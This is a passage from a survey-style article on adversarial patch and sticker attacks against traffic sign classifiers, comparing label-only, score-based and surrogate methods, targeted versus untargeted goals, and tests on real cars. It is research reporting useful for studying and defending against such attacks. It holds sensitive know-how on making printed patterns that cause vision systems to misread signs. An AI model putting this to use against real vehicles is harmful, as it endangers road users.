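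Their first attempts to solve both halves of the problem together failed. They added the simulated views to the boundary method and counted a pattern as successful only if it worked in more than 80% of them. This gave robust patterns, but each covered 59% of the picture and took nearly two million queries. They then optimised the share of successful views directly, which took only 5,500 queries and reached 98% robustness but altered 97% of the picture. A stop sign altered that much has almost entirely become a speed limit sign, so the result is hardly an attack on the classifier. The search had started from a picture of the target sign laid over the real one, and it soon reached a point where no small change to the pattern affected the share of successful views. It then had no usable gradient to show which pixels could be restored.

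GRAPHITE therefore works in two stages. The first starts with the same overlay of the target sign and removes parts of it to expose the real sign beneath. It tests the removal of one small block at a time and measures how much the robustness falls. It then removes the blocks that make the least difference first, continuing as long as the reduction in size outweighs the loss in robustness. The second stage keeps the shape fixed and adjusts the colours inside it, using estimated gradients of the robustness.

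The first stage removes pieces from an overlay that already works, because this produces a range of scores that can guide the search. Feng and colleagues considered the opposite procedure, adding small pieces of the target sign to a clean one and looking for the most effective piece. Almost every piece scored about 0%, because none was enough to change the label in any view, so the scores gave little basis for choosing among them.

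### What the counting costs and achieves

Feng and colleagues ran GRAPHITE on all 1,806 pairs of true and target labels in GTSRB, against the German sign classifier that Eykholt and colleagues had used. On average, the patterns had a transform-robustness of 77.8%, altered 16.6% of the picture and took about 126,000 queries each, but results varied widely between pairs. The changes had to stay within the sign's outline. Without that restriction, average robustness rose to 86.7% and the altered area fell to 14.4%, so keeping a patch on the sign makes the attack harder.

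The query count is high because every measurement requires a full set of views. Ranking 300 blocks with 100 views each takes 30,000 queries before the search removes any. When Feng and colleagues tried the blocks in random order instead of ranking them, the average fell to 62,100 queries, while robustness dropped only from 77.8% to 76.4%.

An extreme version of the attack used only one view per measurement. It found a working pattern for 92.2% of the pairs, with an average of 566 queries and 10.5% of the picture altered. The query count can be a useful sign of how few queries a label-only attack needs, but "working" here means only that the pattern produced the chosen label in at least one simulated view. Average robustness across all the pairs was 19.9%, so patterns failed in about four out of five views on average. Most of the other 125,000 queries in the full attack go into making a pattern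 work from different viewpoints.

To see whether the simulated views resemble real ones, Feng and colleagues printed two of the patterns as stickers and put each on a full-size stop sign. They photographed the sign five times from each of 14 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and did this outdoors, indoors with the lights on and indoors with them off. With the first pattern, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 30", as intended, in 201 of 210 photographs (95.7%). The second pattern, designed to produce the pedestrian warning label, succeeded in 198. Without a sticker, the classifier labelled the sign "stop" in at least 95.7% of the photographs under each kind of lighting.

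They also filmed the sign while driving towards it on private land, and analysed every tenth frame. The speed limit pattern worked in 97.5% of 40 frames and the pedestrian pattern in 82.1% of 39. A detector found and cropped the sign in most frames, but some of the most distant ones needed manual cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped mainly by hand.

Both patterns did better in the photographs than in the simulation, where they had scored 86% and 79%. The simulated views probably included harsher angles and lighting. That is reassuring about the method of measurement, but the physical evidence is narrow. It covers two patterns on one stop sign, and five photographs from the same position are nearly repeats of each other. The photographs were also tested on the same classifier that the search had queried about 131,000 times for each pattern. The test shows that a label-only search can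 produce a printed sticker that works against the model it was made on, but it doesn't show how well the sticker would work against other models.

### One patch for many pictures

An attacker can also count successes across different pictures. In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) searched for a single patch that gives a chosen label to any picture from a class, including pictures not used in the search. Their program, HardBeat, pastes each candidate patch onto a set of pictures and counts how many change to the chosen label. Some pictures in the set are likely to be close to changing at any point in the search, so the count can rise gradually.

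The count still rises in steps, and between steps there is no signal showing whether a change helped. Tao and colleagues write that earlier methods could fail because their random changes were too small to alter the count or so large that the search skipped good patches. HardBeat stores its best earlier patches and sometimes restarts from one of them, or from a mixture of two, to get more use out of queries it has already made. It also gives more weight to the pictures on which the latest change helped.

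The GTSRB tests used 200 randomly chosen pairs of labels and limited the search to 25,000 queries and the patch to just under 5% of the picture. Against a ResNet50 sign classifier, the best of the older label-only methods found a patch with a success rate above 90% for 8 of the 200 pairs. GRAPHITE, restricted to the same patch size, did so for 2. HardBeat at least doubled the best older result, but apparently still fell short of 90% for most pairs. A patch this small, made without access to the classifier's scores, seems to work for some pairs of signs but fall far short for the rest.

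### Four kinds of access on one task

These studies differ in their classifiers, patch sizes and definitions of success, so they cannot show how much an attacker loses by not seeing the scores. Woitschek and Schneider (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, made a more direct comparison. They attacked one GTSRB classifier with different degrees of access, each time trying to make it read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 60". They chose this pair because it is among the hardest, as no other sign shares the stop sign's octagonal shape. The classifier labelled more than 99.9% of the ordinary test pictures correctly.

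With white-box access, they optimised the change to the sign much as Eykholt and colleagues did. With score access, they replaced the true gradient with an estimate. With label-only access, they added random noise to the picture many times and used how often a given label came back in place of the missing scores. GRAPHITE uses the same principle, with simulated views instead of noise. Both methods are difficult to start because a clean stop sign never yields "Speed Limit 60". In this method, the noise therefore has to be strong at first, so that the chosen label turns up by chance.

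The remaining approach is to copy the classifier. The attacker submits a set of pictures, records the labels and trains a surrogate to give the same ones. The attacker then alters the pictures so that the surrogate labels them differently, and submits them to the real classifier. The two models are most likely to disagree on these pictures, so the attacker uses the new labels to correct the surrogate. After several rounds, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute a patch pattern for the real classifier. Unlike a search, this approach does not test candidate patches on the real classifier. It uses the labels to learn how the classifier behaves in general, so the attacker can reuse the surrogate for any number of attacks.

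The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated views that the classifier labelled "Speed Limit 60". In the first column of results, the attack could change the whole sign, however conspicuously. In the second, the optimisation also penalised visible and hard-to-print changes.

| Access | Unlimited change | Less visible change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98.2% | 76.4% |
| Scores | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| Label only | 90.6% | 61.2% |
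| Surrogate with the same design as the target | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| Surrogate with another design, copied using unrelated photographs | 94.8% | 56.3% |

Two further surrogates, both copied using pictures of signs, reached 90.8% and 77.3% with unlimited changes. The one that reached 77.3% was a small network whose design differed most from the target's. It was also the least accurate, classifying 94.4% of the test signs correctly.

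Woitschek and Schneider trained the surrogate in the last row of the table without any pictures of traffic signs, using general photographs and the sign labels the classifier gave them. It still labelled 95.2% of the GTSRB test signs correctly, and it transferred better than a surrogate of the same design trained on real sign pictures, which labelled 99.7% correctly. They suggest that it happened to learn "Speed Limit 60" especially well. If so, a surrogate's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value for a targeted attack, which depends mainly on how well it has learned one label.

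Without the scores, the success rate fell by only two to four percentage points. Each figure comes from a single pattern, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The main disadvantage is the number of queries. Woitschek and Schneider do not report total query counts, but their sample numbers imply about 4,000 queries per step for the best score-guided search and 200,000 per step for the best label-only search, and each search takes many steps. A label-only version that used about 20,000 queries per step had a success rate of 84.3%. An attacker with unlimited queries can thus make up for the missing scores almost completely, though copying the classifier may be more efficient.

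However, the high figures in the first column are weak evidence of how well patches work, because those changes covered the entire sign and were obvious to anyone looking at it. When the changes were concentrated in the most sensitive areas, every attacker's figure fell by more than 20 points, including that of the attacker with access to the model's weights. Woitschek and Schneider also drew a crude version by hand after studying where the computed changes were strongest, and it still produced the chosen label in 46.9% of the views.

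The tests also used no printed patches. The 1,000 views were digital images, altered by the same kinds of rotation, distortion, colour change and noise used during optimisation. A real camera adds effects that the simulation leaves out, so the figures are useful for comparing kinds of access but much less useful for predicting whether an attack would succeed on a street.

### Transfer between sign classifiers

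Copying a classifier takes queries too, so an attacker who cannot make any has to create the patch on another sign classifier and rely on it transferring. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Outline of Deception*. They trained four networks of different designs on a Chinese dataset of 58 sign types and generated untargeted patches with full access to one network at a time. The patches cover less than 10% of the picture on average. Each forms a thin band along the edge of the sign, coloured to blend in, and leaves the number or symbol uncovered.

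The patches had success rates of 80% to 92% on the network used to make them. Ji and colleagues then tested successful patches on the other three networks, where up to 74.0% succeeded again. Patches made on the three more modern networks did much worse against the fourth, an older and simpler design. Because this test included only patches that had already worked once, an attacker starting from scratch would have a lower overall chance of success.

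For a physical test, Ji and colleagues printed signs bearing the patches that had transferred best on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, either straight on or 15 degrees to the side. The patches fooled their own network in 78.3% of the photographs and the other three networks in 43.3% to 51.7%. Success fell with distance even over this one-metre range, which they attribute partly to the small size of the prints. All four networks had read the clean prints correctly, so the errors came from the patches.

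A patch had roughly even odds of causing some error on an unfamiliar network, which would be a serious weakness if it held on the road. But the test conditions favoured the attacker, because all four networks were trained on the same pictures and used the same labels. A carmaker's classifier has probably been trained on different pictures, with a different set of labels.

Forcing a chosen label on an unfamiliar network is harder still, at least with ordinary patches. In Chen and colleagues' tests on photographs, targeted patches computed with white-box access to one network succeeded on another at most 0.2% of the time. Their own patches, cut from real photographs of the target class, transferred in 10% to 20% of cases. Every network that has learned to recognise an object can respond to a piece of it, whereas a computed pattern may exploit a peculiarity of one network. Woitschek and Schneider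 achieved much higher rates by training surrogates on the target network's outputs and altering the whole sign.

### Could anyone put these queries to a car?

At the pace of Wang and colleagues' car tests, GRAPHITE's 126,000 queries would take about 770 hours of driving. The 566-query version would take three and a half hours, plus return trips, and would require printing 566 patterns. The resulting pattern would typically fail in four out of five views.

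These searches also assume that the attacker can submit an exact picture and get a label that depends only on that picture. GRAPHITE compares patterns under a controlled set of simulated angles and lighting, and DevoPatch moves the edge of a rectangle by a few pixels at a time. On a road, the light and the car's position change between approaches, so the label may change for reasons unrelated to the pattern. The attacker would have to repeat each query several times to be sure that the pattern caused the change, which would multiply the number of queries. Copying the car's classifier has the same problem, because the surrogate has to learn from the labels of a large number of pictures, many with changes too fine to survive printing.

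These query counts are much more realistic for a model that accepts image files. Tao and colleagues trained house-number classifiers on two commercial platforms, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, and attacked them through the ordinary prediction service. Using only the returned labels, they made patches with an average success rate of 74%. Such a service can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious series of similar pictures, but it still has to answer its customers. Salmani and colleagues point out that some queries may also have worse consequences for the attacker than others. For instance, on a platform that screens for forbidden images, a query that triggers the filter can get the attacker's account closed, so the total number of queries may understate the effort. For a carmaker or supplier testing its own classifier, 126,000 queries take a modest amount of computing.

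An outsider can therefore use only patches made on public models. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations on production cars, and 28 had no effect.

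## How much harder is it to force a chosen label than any wrong label?

A targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted attack on the same picture under the same limits, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The difference in difficulty varies enormously with the labels. Changing about one per cent of the picture can be enough to make a classifier read one speed limit as another, but GRAPHITE could not make a classifier read a yield sign as a stop sign even by altering the whole sign. On photographs, attacks tested with both goals needed patches roughly two to three times as large to force a chosen label as to cause any wrong label, and most also needed many more queries.

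### One condition out of 42, or all 42

In terms of the network's raw values z, an untargeted attack on a picture with true label y succeeds if

z_r > z_y for at least one label r ≠ y

A targeted attack with chosen label y\* succeeds if

z_y\* > z_r for every label r ≠ y\*

GTSRB has 43 classes, so an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 42 wrong labels scores higher than the true one. In a targeted attack, the patch must make the chosen label score higher than all 42 others at once, which include the true label and the 41 remaining wrong ones.

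Suppose that a_t is the area of the smallest patch that makes the classifier give a certain picture the label t. The smallest patch that causes any error then has the area

a_any = min a_t, taken over all labels t ≠ y

The untargeted goal is thus exactly as hard as the easiest target. An attacker who wants that label faces no extra difficulty, while one who wants a label picked at random faces, on average, extra difficulty equal to the mean of the a_t minus their minimum. This gap depends on how unequal the a_t are. If all the wrong labels were equally hard to reach, the two goals would be equally hard, however many labels the classifier had.

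This rule applies to the best possible patches, which a search may not find. DevoPatch, the label-only attack that pastes in a piece of a photograph, needed slightly fewer queries for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, although its targeted patches were more than twice as large. Researchers also tend to allow more queries for targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues, Croce and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one, so their success rates understate how much harder targeted attacks are.

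An attacker who can see the scores can combine the 42 conditions into one number. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) attacks sign classifiers with projected patterns of infrared light and minimises a targeted margin, the highest value among the other labels minus the value of the chosen one. The margin turns negative when the chosen label wins, whereas no fixed value of the cross-entropy marks that point. On the toy stop sign, with "speed limit" as the target, the margin computed from the scores is 0.20 for Alteration C and 0.15 for Alteration A. The cross-entropy was the same for both, but the margin is lower for A because its strongest rival, "yield" at 0.40, is easier to overtake than "stop" at 0.45 in C.

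### Removing evidence and adding it

A patch could hide everything that marks the toy sign as a stop sign and change nothing else. The raw value for "stop" would drop sharply, and the softmax would divide its score between the other two labels in proportion to what they already had. "Yield" would rise from 0.25 to 0.56 and "speed limit" from 0.20 to 0.44. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but an attacker who wanted "speed limit" would fail because "yield" still scores higher. Hiding the stop sign more thoroughly would not change that order, so this attacker has to put something on the sign that raises the raw value for "speed limit".

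Yang and colleagues say this is why single-colour patches, which remove information but add none, did poorly in their targeted tests. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a chosen wrong label. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with up to ten textured patches allowed per photograph. The percentages in the first column are the size of each patch.

| Patches | Chosen label forced | Average area covered | Average queries |
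|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, random search | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Plain coloured rectangles, learned placement | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Textured patches of 2% | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| Textured patches of 4% | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| Textured patches of 10% | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

Plain coloured rectangles had never failed in the untargeted tests on this network, but they forced the chosen label only about one time in four and covered more than three times the area. Textured patches still succeeded almost every time, but they covered more of the picture and needed more queries. With patches of 4% for both goals, the area covered roughly doubled, from 5.1% to 10.0% of the picture, and the number of queries rose from 1,137 to 8,643. The best untargeted version covered only 3.1%. Results on three other networks were similar. An attacker can also accept a larger covered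 area in return for fewer queries, since a larger piece of texture carries more evidence for the target and the search has to place fewer of them.

This explanation fits the results well, but it is too simple. If plain patches only removed evidence, they would almost never produce a label picked at random from about a thousand, but they did for a quarter of the photographs. The attacker chooses what to leave visible, which may be a second object or a background that suggests another label. A coloured rectangle also adds edges and colour. In the untargeted tests on ResNet-50, choosing the colour instead of using grey reduced the average patch area from 6.6% to 5.4%, so even a plain colour seems to help the attack. The evidence that patches add is not only texture, because the textured patches worked about as well against a network trained to rely on shape.

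### The same searches with both goals

Croce and colleagues ran each of their patch attacks on ImageNet with both goals. For the untargeted tests, they used a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture, and allowed up to 10,000 queries. For the targeted tests, they picked the target label at random for each picture and allowed a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, or 3.2%, and up to 50,000 queries. The table shows the success rates.

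| Attack | VGG, any wrong label | VGG, chosen label | ResNet, any wrong label | ResNet, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98.3% | 99.4% | 82.2% | 94.8% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 72.7% | 79.5% | 55.6% |
| Estimated gradients | 55.1% | 23.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| PatchAttack, one patch | 46.1% | 5.1% | 49.0% | 6.0% |

Every black-box attack did worse at forcing a chosen label, even with four times the patch area and five times the queries. Patch-RS, the random search, came closest to making up the difference, but its median number of queries rose from about 430 on both networks to 14,400 on VGG and 34,800 on ResNet. PatchAttack almost always succeeded in its designers' targeted tests, where it could cover a tenth of the picture with several patches, but it rarely succeeded with a single patch covering 3.2%.

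The white-box results suggest that the difficulty lies in finding a targeted patch without the model's weights. With access to ResNet's weights, an attacker could force the chosen label on 94.8% of the pictures with a patch of 3.2%. Such patches therefore exist for nearly every picture, but Patch-RS, which works without the weights, found them for only 55.6%. That gap is 39 percentage points, compared with less than three in the untargeted tests. This is probably because a random change to a patch has a fair chance of raising the score of one of the many wrong labels, but only a small chance of raising the score of one particular label. The same applies to estimated gradients, which sample random directions.

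Croce and colleagues changed the patch size, the query limit and the goal together, so these figures cannot show how much harder the targeted goal alone makes an attack. They indicate that having no access to the model's internals hinders an attacker who needs a chosen label much more than one who accepts any wrong label. The label-only tests in the previous section, where Patch-RS almost never produced the chosen label, support this.

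### Some chosen labels are nearly free

An average over random targets doesn't show how much harder some are to force than others. Feng and colleagues ran GRAPHITE, the label-only search that counts successes over many simulated views, on every pair of German signs. They report separate results for ten varied signs, which make 90 pairs. The patterns lie on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all.

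| Real sign | Chosen label | Pixels altered | Transform-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | Speed limit 30 | 13 | 97% |
| Pedestrians | Caution | 28 | 100% |
| Yield | Turn left ahead | 81 | 92% |
| Stop | Speed limit 30 | 88 | 86% |
| Stop | Yield | 96 | 82% |
| Yield | Stop | 436 | 0% |

The first pattern changes 1.3% of the picture. Both signs are white discs with a red border and differ only in one digit, so most of the evidence for the chosen label is already there. The reverse attack, from 30 to 80, took 18 pixels and worked in 88% of the views. The pedestrian and caution signs are both triangular warnings, and turning either into the other took fewer than 30 pixels. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign requires changing the colour and apparent shape as well as the symbol, and the altered area is nearly seven times as large as for the two speed limit signs.

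The difficulty also depends on which sign is being changed into which. GRAPHITE made a classifier read a stop sign as a yield sign fairly easily, but the reverse attack altered all 436 pixels of the yield sign and never produced "stop". Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the yield sign's triangular shape, which is hard to overcome and leaves too little room for the whole target sign. The search starts with an overlay of the stop sign, and the octagon loses its corners and edges when it has to fit inside a triangle. If the classifier does not label what remains as a stop sign in any view, there are no successes to count and the search has nothing to improve on.

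GRAPHITE ended up altering the entire sign in 14 of the 90 pairs, all of which start from a triangular sign. Shape doesn't fully explain this, because the search needed only 81 pixels to turn the yield sign, also a triangle, into the round blue "turn left ahead" sign. It turned the same sign into the round roundabout sign in 87% of the views, but could not do so with either of the other two triangles. The method may also cause some of the difficulty. Feng and colleagues suggest that shrinking the picture of the target sign to fit inside the real one might help. Their white-box attack, which could read the network's weights, exceeded 80% robustness on 84 of the same 90 pairs. Working patterns therefore exist for at least eight of the 14 hardest pairs, but the label-only search failed to find them, as in the Patch-RS tests.

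The 90 results also give a rough estimate of how much harder it is to force a chosen label on a sign than any wrong label. For each of the ten signs, an attacker who wanted any error could choose the target that needed the smallest change. These ten patterns average 46 pixels, or 4.5% of the picture, and each works in at least 79% of the views. The average over all 90 pairs is 172 pixels, or 16.8%. Without the 14 pairs in which the whole sign changed, that average falls to 127 pixels, still almost three times the average for the easiest targets.

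This probably understates the gap in area. It counts only nine alternatives for each sign instead of 42, and every pattern starts from a picture of another sign, although an untargeted attacker might do better by hiding something. But an attacker would have to know which target is easiest. Trying all nine would take nine searches of about 126,000 queries each, though resemblance between signs is often a good guide to the easiest target.

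### Why label-only attacks start from the target

Like GRAPHITE, most label-only attacks with a chosen label start from a picture that already has that label and work backwards. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) attribute the difficulty of such attacks to the fact that pictures a classifier gives one specific label usually occupy a narrow, isolated region in the space of all possible pictures. A targeted attacker has to find that region, while an untargeted attacker only has to leave the region of the true label, in almost any direction.

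Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how much a picture of the target class helps to force the chosen label. They started from 5,000 correctly classified pictures in each of three datasets. They moved away from each one in a straight line, raising pixel values where a second picture was brighter and lowering them by the same amount where it was darker. They then checked 200 points along the line for the chosen label. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the table are collections of very small photographs.

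| Dataset | Labels | Reached the target, unrelated second picture | Reached the target, second picture from the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

With ten labels, a line in an unrelated direction reaches the chosen label fairly often, and pointing the line toward a picture of the target class nearly doubles the chance. With a thousand labels, using such a picture raises the chance almost twentyfold. A German sign classifier has 43 labels, which puts it between the first two rows, but the percentages may not apply to it because signs resemble one another more than photographs do.

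The starting picture made a large difference to complete attacks as well. RayS, a label-only method designed for untargeted attacks, uses no picture of the target. When Yuan and colleagues used it to force chosen labels on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it never succeeded within 5,000 queries. Their own method refines its result with the same search as RayS but starts from a picture of the target class. It succeeded on 40.2% of the pictures when it had one target picture and 77.4% when it had 30 to draw on. For most photographs, an attacker has to collect examples of the target class, but the official design of every road sign is public, so this requirement is hardly an obstacle for signs.

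Swaminathan and Akgün also start from a picture of the target class and blend it gradually into the original. They change the smooth areas first and keep the target object's outlines for as long as possible, because classifiers rely on such edges. On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, their method closed 60% of the distance to the original in 251 queries on average, while the next fastest method needed 845. Progress is much slower after that. They switch to an older method after about 600 queries, when theirs stops making progress, and on ResNet-50 the median distance still falls tenfold between the 1,000th query and the 20,000th. A targeted attacker limited to a few hundred queries can therefore get the chosen label, but only on a picture that is still very different from the original.

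Both of these methods alter the whole image rather than adding a patch, but their results help explain why DevoPatch and GRAPHITE, the label-only patch attacks that do force a chosen label, start with real pieces of the target. The image then contains evidence for the chosen label from the first query, and the search only has to find how much of that evidence can be removed without losing the label.

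### Both goals on traffic signs

Most direct comparisons of targeted and untargeted attacks use ImageNet. The closest comparison for black-box patches on road signs is a short experiment in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which used a collection of Chinese street scenes. The attack computes a patch on two surrogate models, then queries the real model to adjust the patch's position and the weight of each surrogate. It caused some wrong label in 68.6% of cases, with an average of 36 queries. It forced a chosen label about two-thirds as often, in 45.6% of cases, with an average of 45 queries.

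The attacked model, NanoDet, is a detector, but in the examples shown it still finds the sign and only mislabels it. The low query counts are not comparable with those of Patch-RS or GRAPHITE, because the attack relied heavily on surrogate models. The patch was always 30 by 15 pixels, so it covered a larger share of a distant sign than of a near one.

Wei and colleagues designed the attack for face recognition, where the untargeted goal is to avoid being recognised and the targeted goal is to pass for a particular person. On three face recognition networks, the targeted success rate was 22 to 24 percentage points lower than the untargeted rate, almost the same gap as on the signs. They also tested printed patches on real faces. When the lighting changed, one network still failed to recognise the wearer in nearly 100% of the video frames, but the share in which it identified the wearer as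 the chosen person fell from 83% to 41%. It sometimes identified the wearer as a third person instead. Like the imprecise cropping in Eykholt and colleagues' tests, a change in lighting can move a picture out of the narrow region that gets the chosen label without moving it back into the region of the true label.

Zimmer and colleagues tested both targeted and untargeted attacks on sign classifiers, with access to the classifiers' scores, but they used infrared light instead of patches. They note that earlier infrared attacks using equipment cheaper than a precise projector could cause only untargeted errors. Such attacks can lower a model's confidence in the true label but offer too little control to raise its confidence in a particular wrong one. Zimmer and colleagues caused targeted errors with inexpensive equipment, so the limit is control rather than cost. The table gives their results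 on digital images with simulated dim light.

| Goal | GTSRB success | Average queries | LISA success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign, any wrong label | 95.1% | 68 | 98.0% | 72 |
| Speed limit to the highest limit | 99.9% | 28 | 100% | 31 |
| Speed limit to the lowest limit | 96.1% | 128 | 100% | 16 |
| Stop sign to a chosen speed limit | 76.4% | 376 | 98.5% | 91 |

Two of the targeted attacks on GTSRB did better than the untargeted one, but they used only speed limit signs, while the untargeted test used all kinds of signs. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that a targeted attack is never easier. As with GRAPHITE, changing one speed limit into another was easy, and turning a stop sign into a speed limit was much harder. Yield signs were also difficult to disguise. Attacks that started from them reached at most 85%, compared with 98% for those that started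 from a priority road sign.

On LISA, the gap between targeted and untargeted success almost disappeared. The LISA classifier, for American signs, has fewer labels, and the pattern in these tests could cover up to three-quarters of the picture, so the result may not hold for a small patch. On GTSRB, the gap widened in much brighter simulated light, which weakens the projection. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 68% of the time, but the classifier read a stop sign as the chosen speed limit only 15% of the time.

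In the physical tests, however, the targeted patterns succeeded more often than the untargeted ones. A camera in a car moving at 10 km/h filmed signs under ten patterns for each goal. The classifier labeled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit in 96.3% of the frames, while the untargeted patterns caused an error in 84.8%. Each goal was tested on only one type of sign, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a targeted pattern can work reliably once the search has found a strong one.

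## Do these attacks work on cars on sale?

In most published road tests, the researchers supply the classifier as well as the patch. Eykholt, Feng, Zimmer and their colleagues all filmed signs from a moving car, then ran the video through networks they had chosen. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a study of signs marked with fluorescent ink, did the same with a Tesla Model Y. A dashcam in the Tesla recorded the sign and sent the video to a separate computer that simulated the sign recognition, so the results apply to the models on that computer, not to Tesla's software.

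A production system differs from such a test in ways that can help or hinder an attacker. Its detector may miss the sign or crop it less neatly than the attacker assumed. The sign also grows in the frame as the car approaches, so a pattern has to work at many sizes. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 30 metres in about two seconds, during which a camera that takes 30 pictures a second records about 65. A single misread frame may have no effect or may decide the outcome, depending on how the software combines the frames. The attacker usually doesn't know how the software does this or which networks it uses.

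*The Fluorescent Veil* suggests how much the attacker's goal matters when a detector is involved. The researchers used an ultraviolet lamp to make the ink glow and repeated the test in increasingly bright surroundings. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack worked on four of the research models.

| Goal | Model | 200 lux | 3,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sign appear | YOLOv3 (detector) | 98.3% | 89.6% |
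| Make a sign appear | Faster R-CNN (detector) | 98.7% | 83.4% |
| Hide a sign | YOLOv3 (detector) | 91.6% | 31.5% |
| Hide a sign | Faster R-CNN (detector) | 87.8% | 25.9% |
| Cause a wrong label | ResNet50 (classifier) | 100% | 84.1% |
| Cause a wrong label | MobileNet v2 (classifier) | 98.9% | 74.6% |

All three attacks weakened in brighter light, the hiding attack by far the most. Even 3,000 lux is dim for a road in daytime. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux during their afternoon tests on production cars.

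### How far the usual test networks can be trusted

Much of the research on sign classifiers, including GRAPHITE and Etim and Szefer's sticker search, relies on LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN, the two networks that Eykholt and colleagues introduced. If these networks are unusually easy to fool, many published success rates are higher than the same attacks would achieve on other classifiers.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) tested this by training eight network designs twice, once on the American LISA signs and once on the German GTSRB signs, to separate the effect of the design from that of the training pictures. Three of the designs are common in this field: those of LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and CNN-STN, which straightens the sign before classifying it. The other five, including ResNet18 and MobileNetv2, are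 general-purpose image classifiers of similar or smaller size.

Pavlitska and colleagues had full access to each network and computed patterns for a stop sign and a 30 speed limit sign, each meant to produce one chosen label. One version of each pattern was subtle enough to pass for dirt or graffiti, while the other could be conspicuous. The customary networks were clearly easier to fool on the digital images. When the subtle pattern had to turn an American stop sign into a 45 mph limit, the three customary networks gave that label with 80% to 95% confidence, while ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet gave it with only 31% to 47%. MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions. MobileNetv2 was also as accurate as LISA-CNN on clean American signs, at 99.71%, so its resistance did not come with lower accuracy there.

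They then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. This test covered only the three usual designs. The table shows how often each network gave the chosen label.

| Design | Training pictures | Restrained pattern | Conspicuous pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
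| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

The restrained pattern always worked on the usual LISA-CNN, which is trained on American signs, but almost never on the same design trained on German signs. Pavlitska and colleagues think the American collection makes networks more vulnerable because it is smaller. Under the conspicuous pattern, the American version of CNN-STN gave the chosen label to the digital image with 99.99% confidence, but it never gave that label to the printed sign. The computed changes were almost invisible and may have been lost in printing, but Pavlitska and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

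The low figures for German signs do not prove safety, however. The printed stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and of GRAPHITE fooled GTSRB-CNN most of the time. Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs to compute theirs, whereas Pavlitska and colleagues used only simulated variations and based each of their percentages on a single printed sign. A rate of 0% means only that the network never gave the attacker's chosen label, and it may still have given another wrong one.

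The comparison does establish that a success rate on LISA-CNN is very weak evidence about any other classifier, especially one trained on a carmaker's much larger collection. Pavlitska and colleagues advise testing new attacks on a wider range of networks. A year later, Ji and colleagues still used GTSRB-CNN to make the patches for their printed test, although they also tried them on three other networks. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used 12 models, all of them research models, for their infrared attack at distances of up to 20 metres.

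### The first production cars

The first reported success against a car's own sign recognition came from the automotive supplier Harman. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) had no access to the car's network, so they designed altered speed limit signs to fool classifiers they had trained themselves and relied on the attack transferring to the car. They changed the shading of the whole sign instead of adding a patch, using greys that a driver might take for wear or sun damage. They designed each sign to be read as a specific wrong speed limit.

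Morgulis and colleagues at first guessed that fewer than 5% of their signs would transfer to the car, so they screened about 1,500 candidates in the laboratory against a second network with a different design. About 100 fooled it in more than 90% of the views, and the team chose some of these by hand to print at full size. They put the printed signs up around a test track in the Negev desert, mixed with unaltered ones, and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h.

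Morgulis and colleagues read the system's output from the car's internal data network and saw four outcomes. The car read the true limit, read the chosen false limit, did not react, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute because the system froze. They counted the false limit and the freeze as successes. By that measure, about 40% of the printed signs worked, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

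This figure applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, so the success rate for all the candidates could be far lower. It also combines two outcomes, so the share of signs that produced the chosen limit may be well below 40%. Morgulis and colleagues counted "no reaction" as a failure because ignoring a doctored sign is a sensible response, but an attacker who only wanted the car to miss the sign would count it as a success. The researchers list no case in which the car displayed a third speed limit, so a sign that failed to produce the chosen label on this car apparently produced the true one or none.

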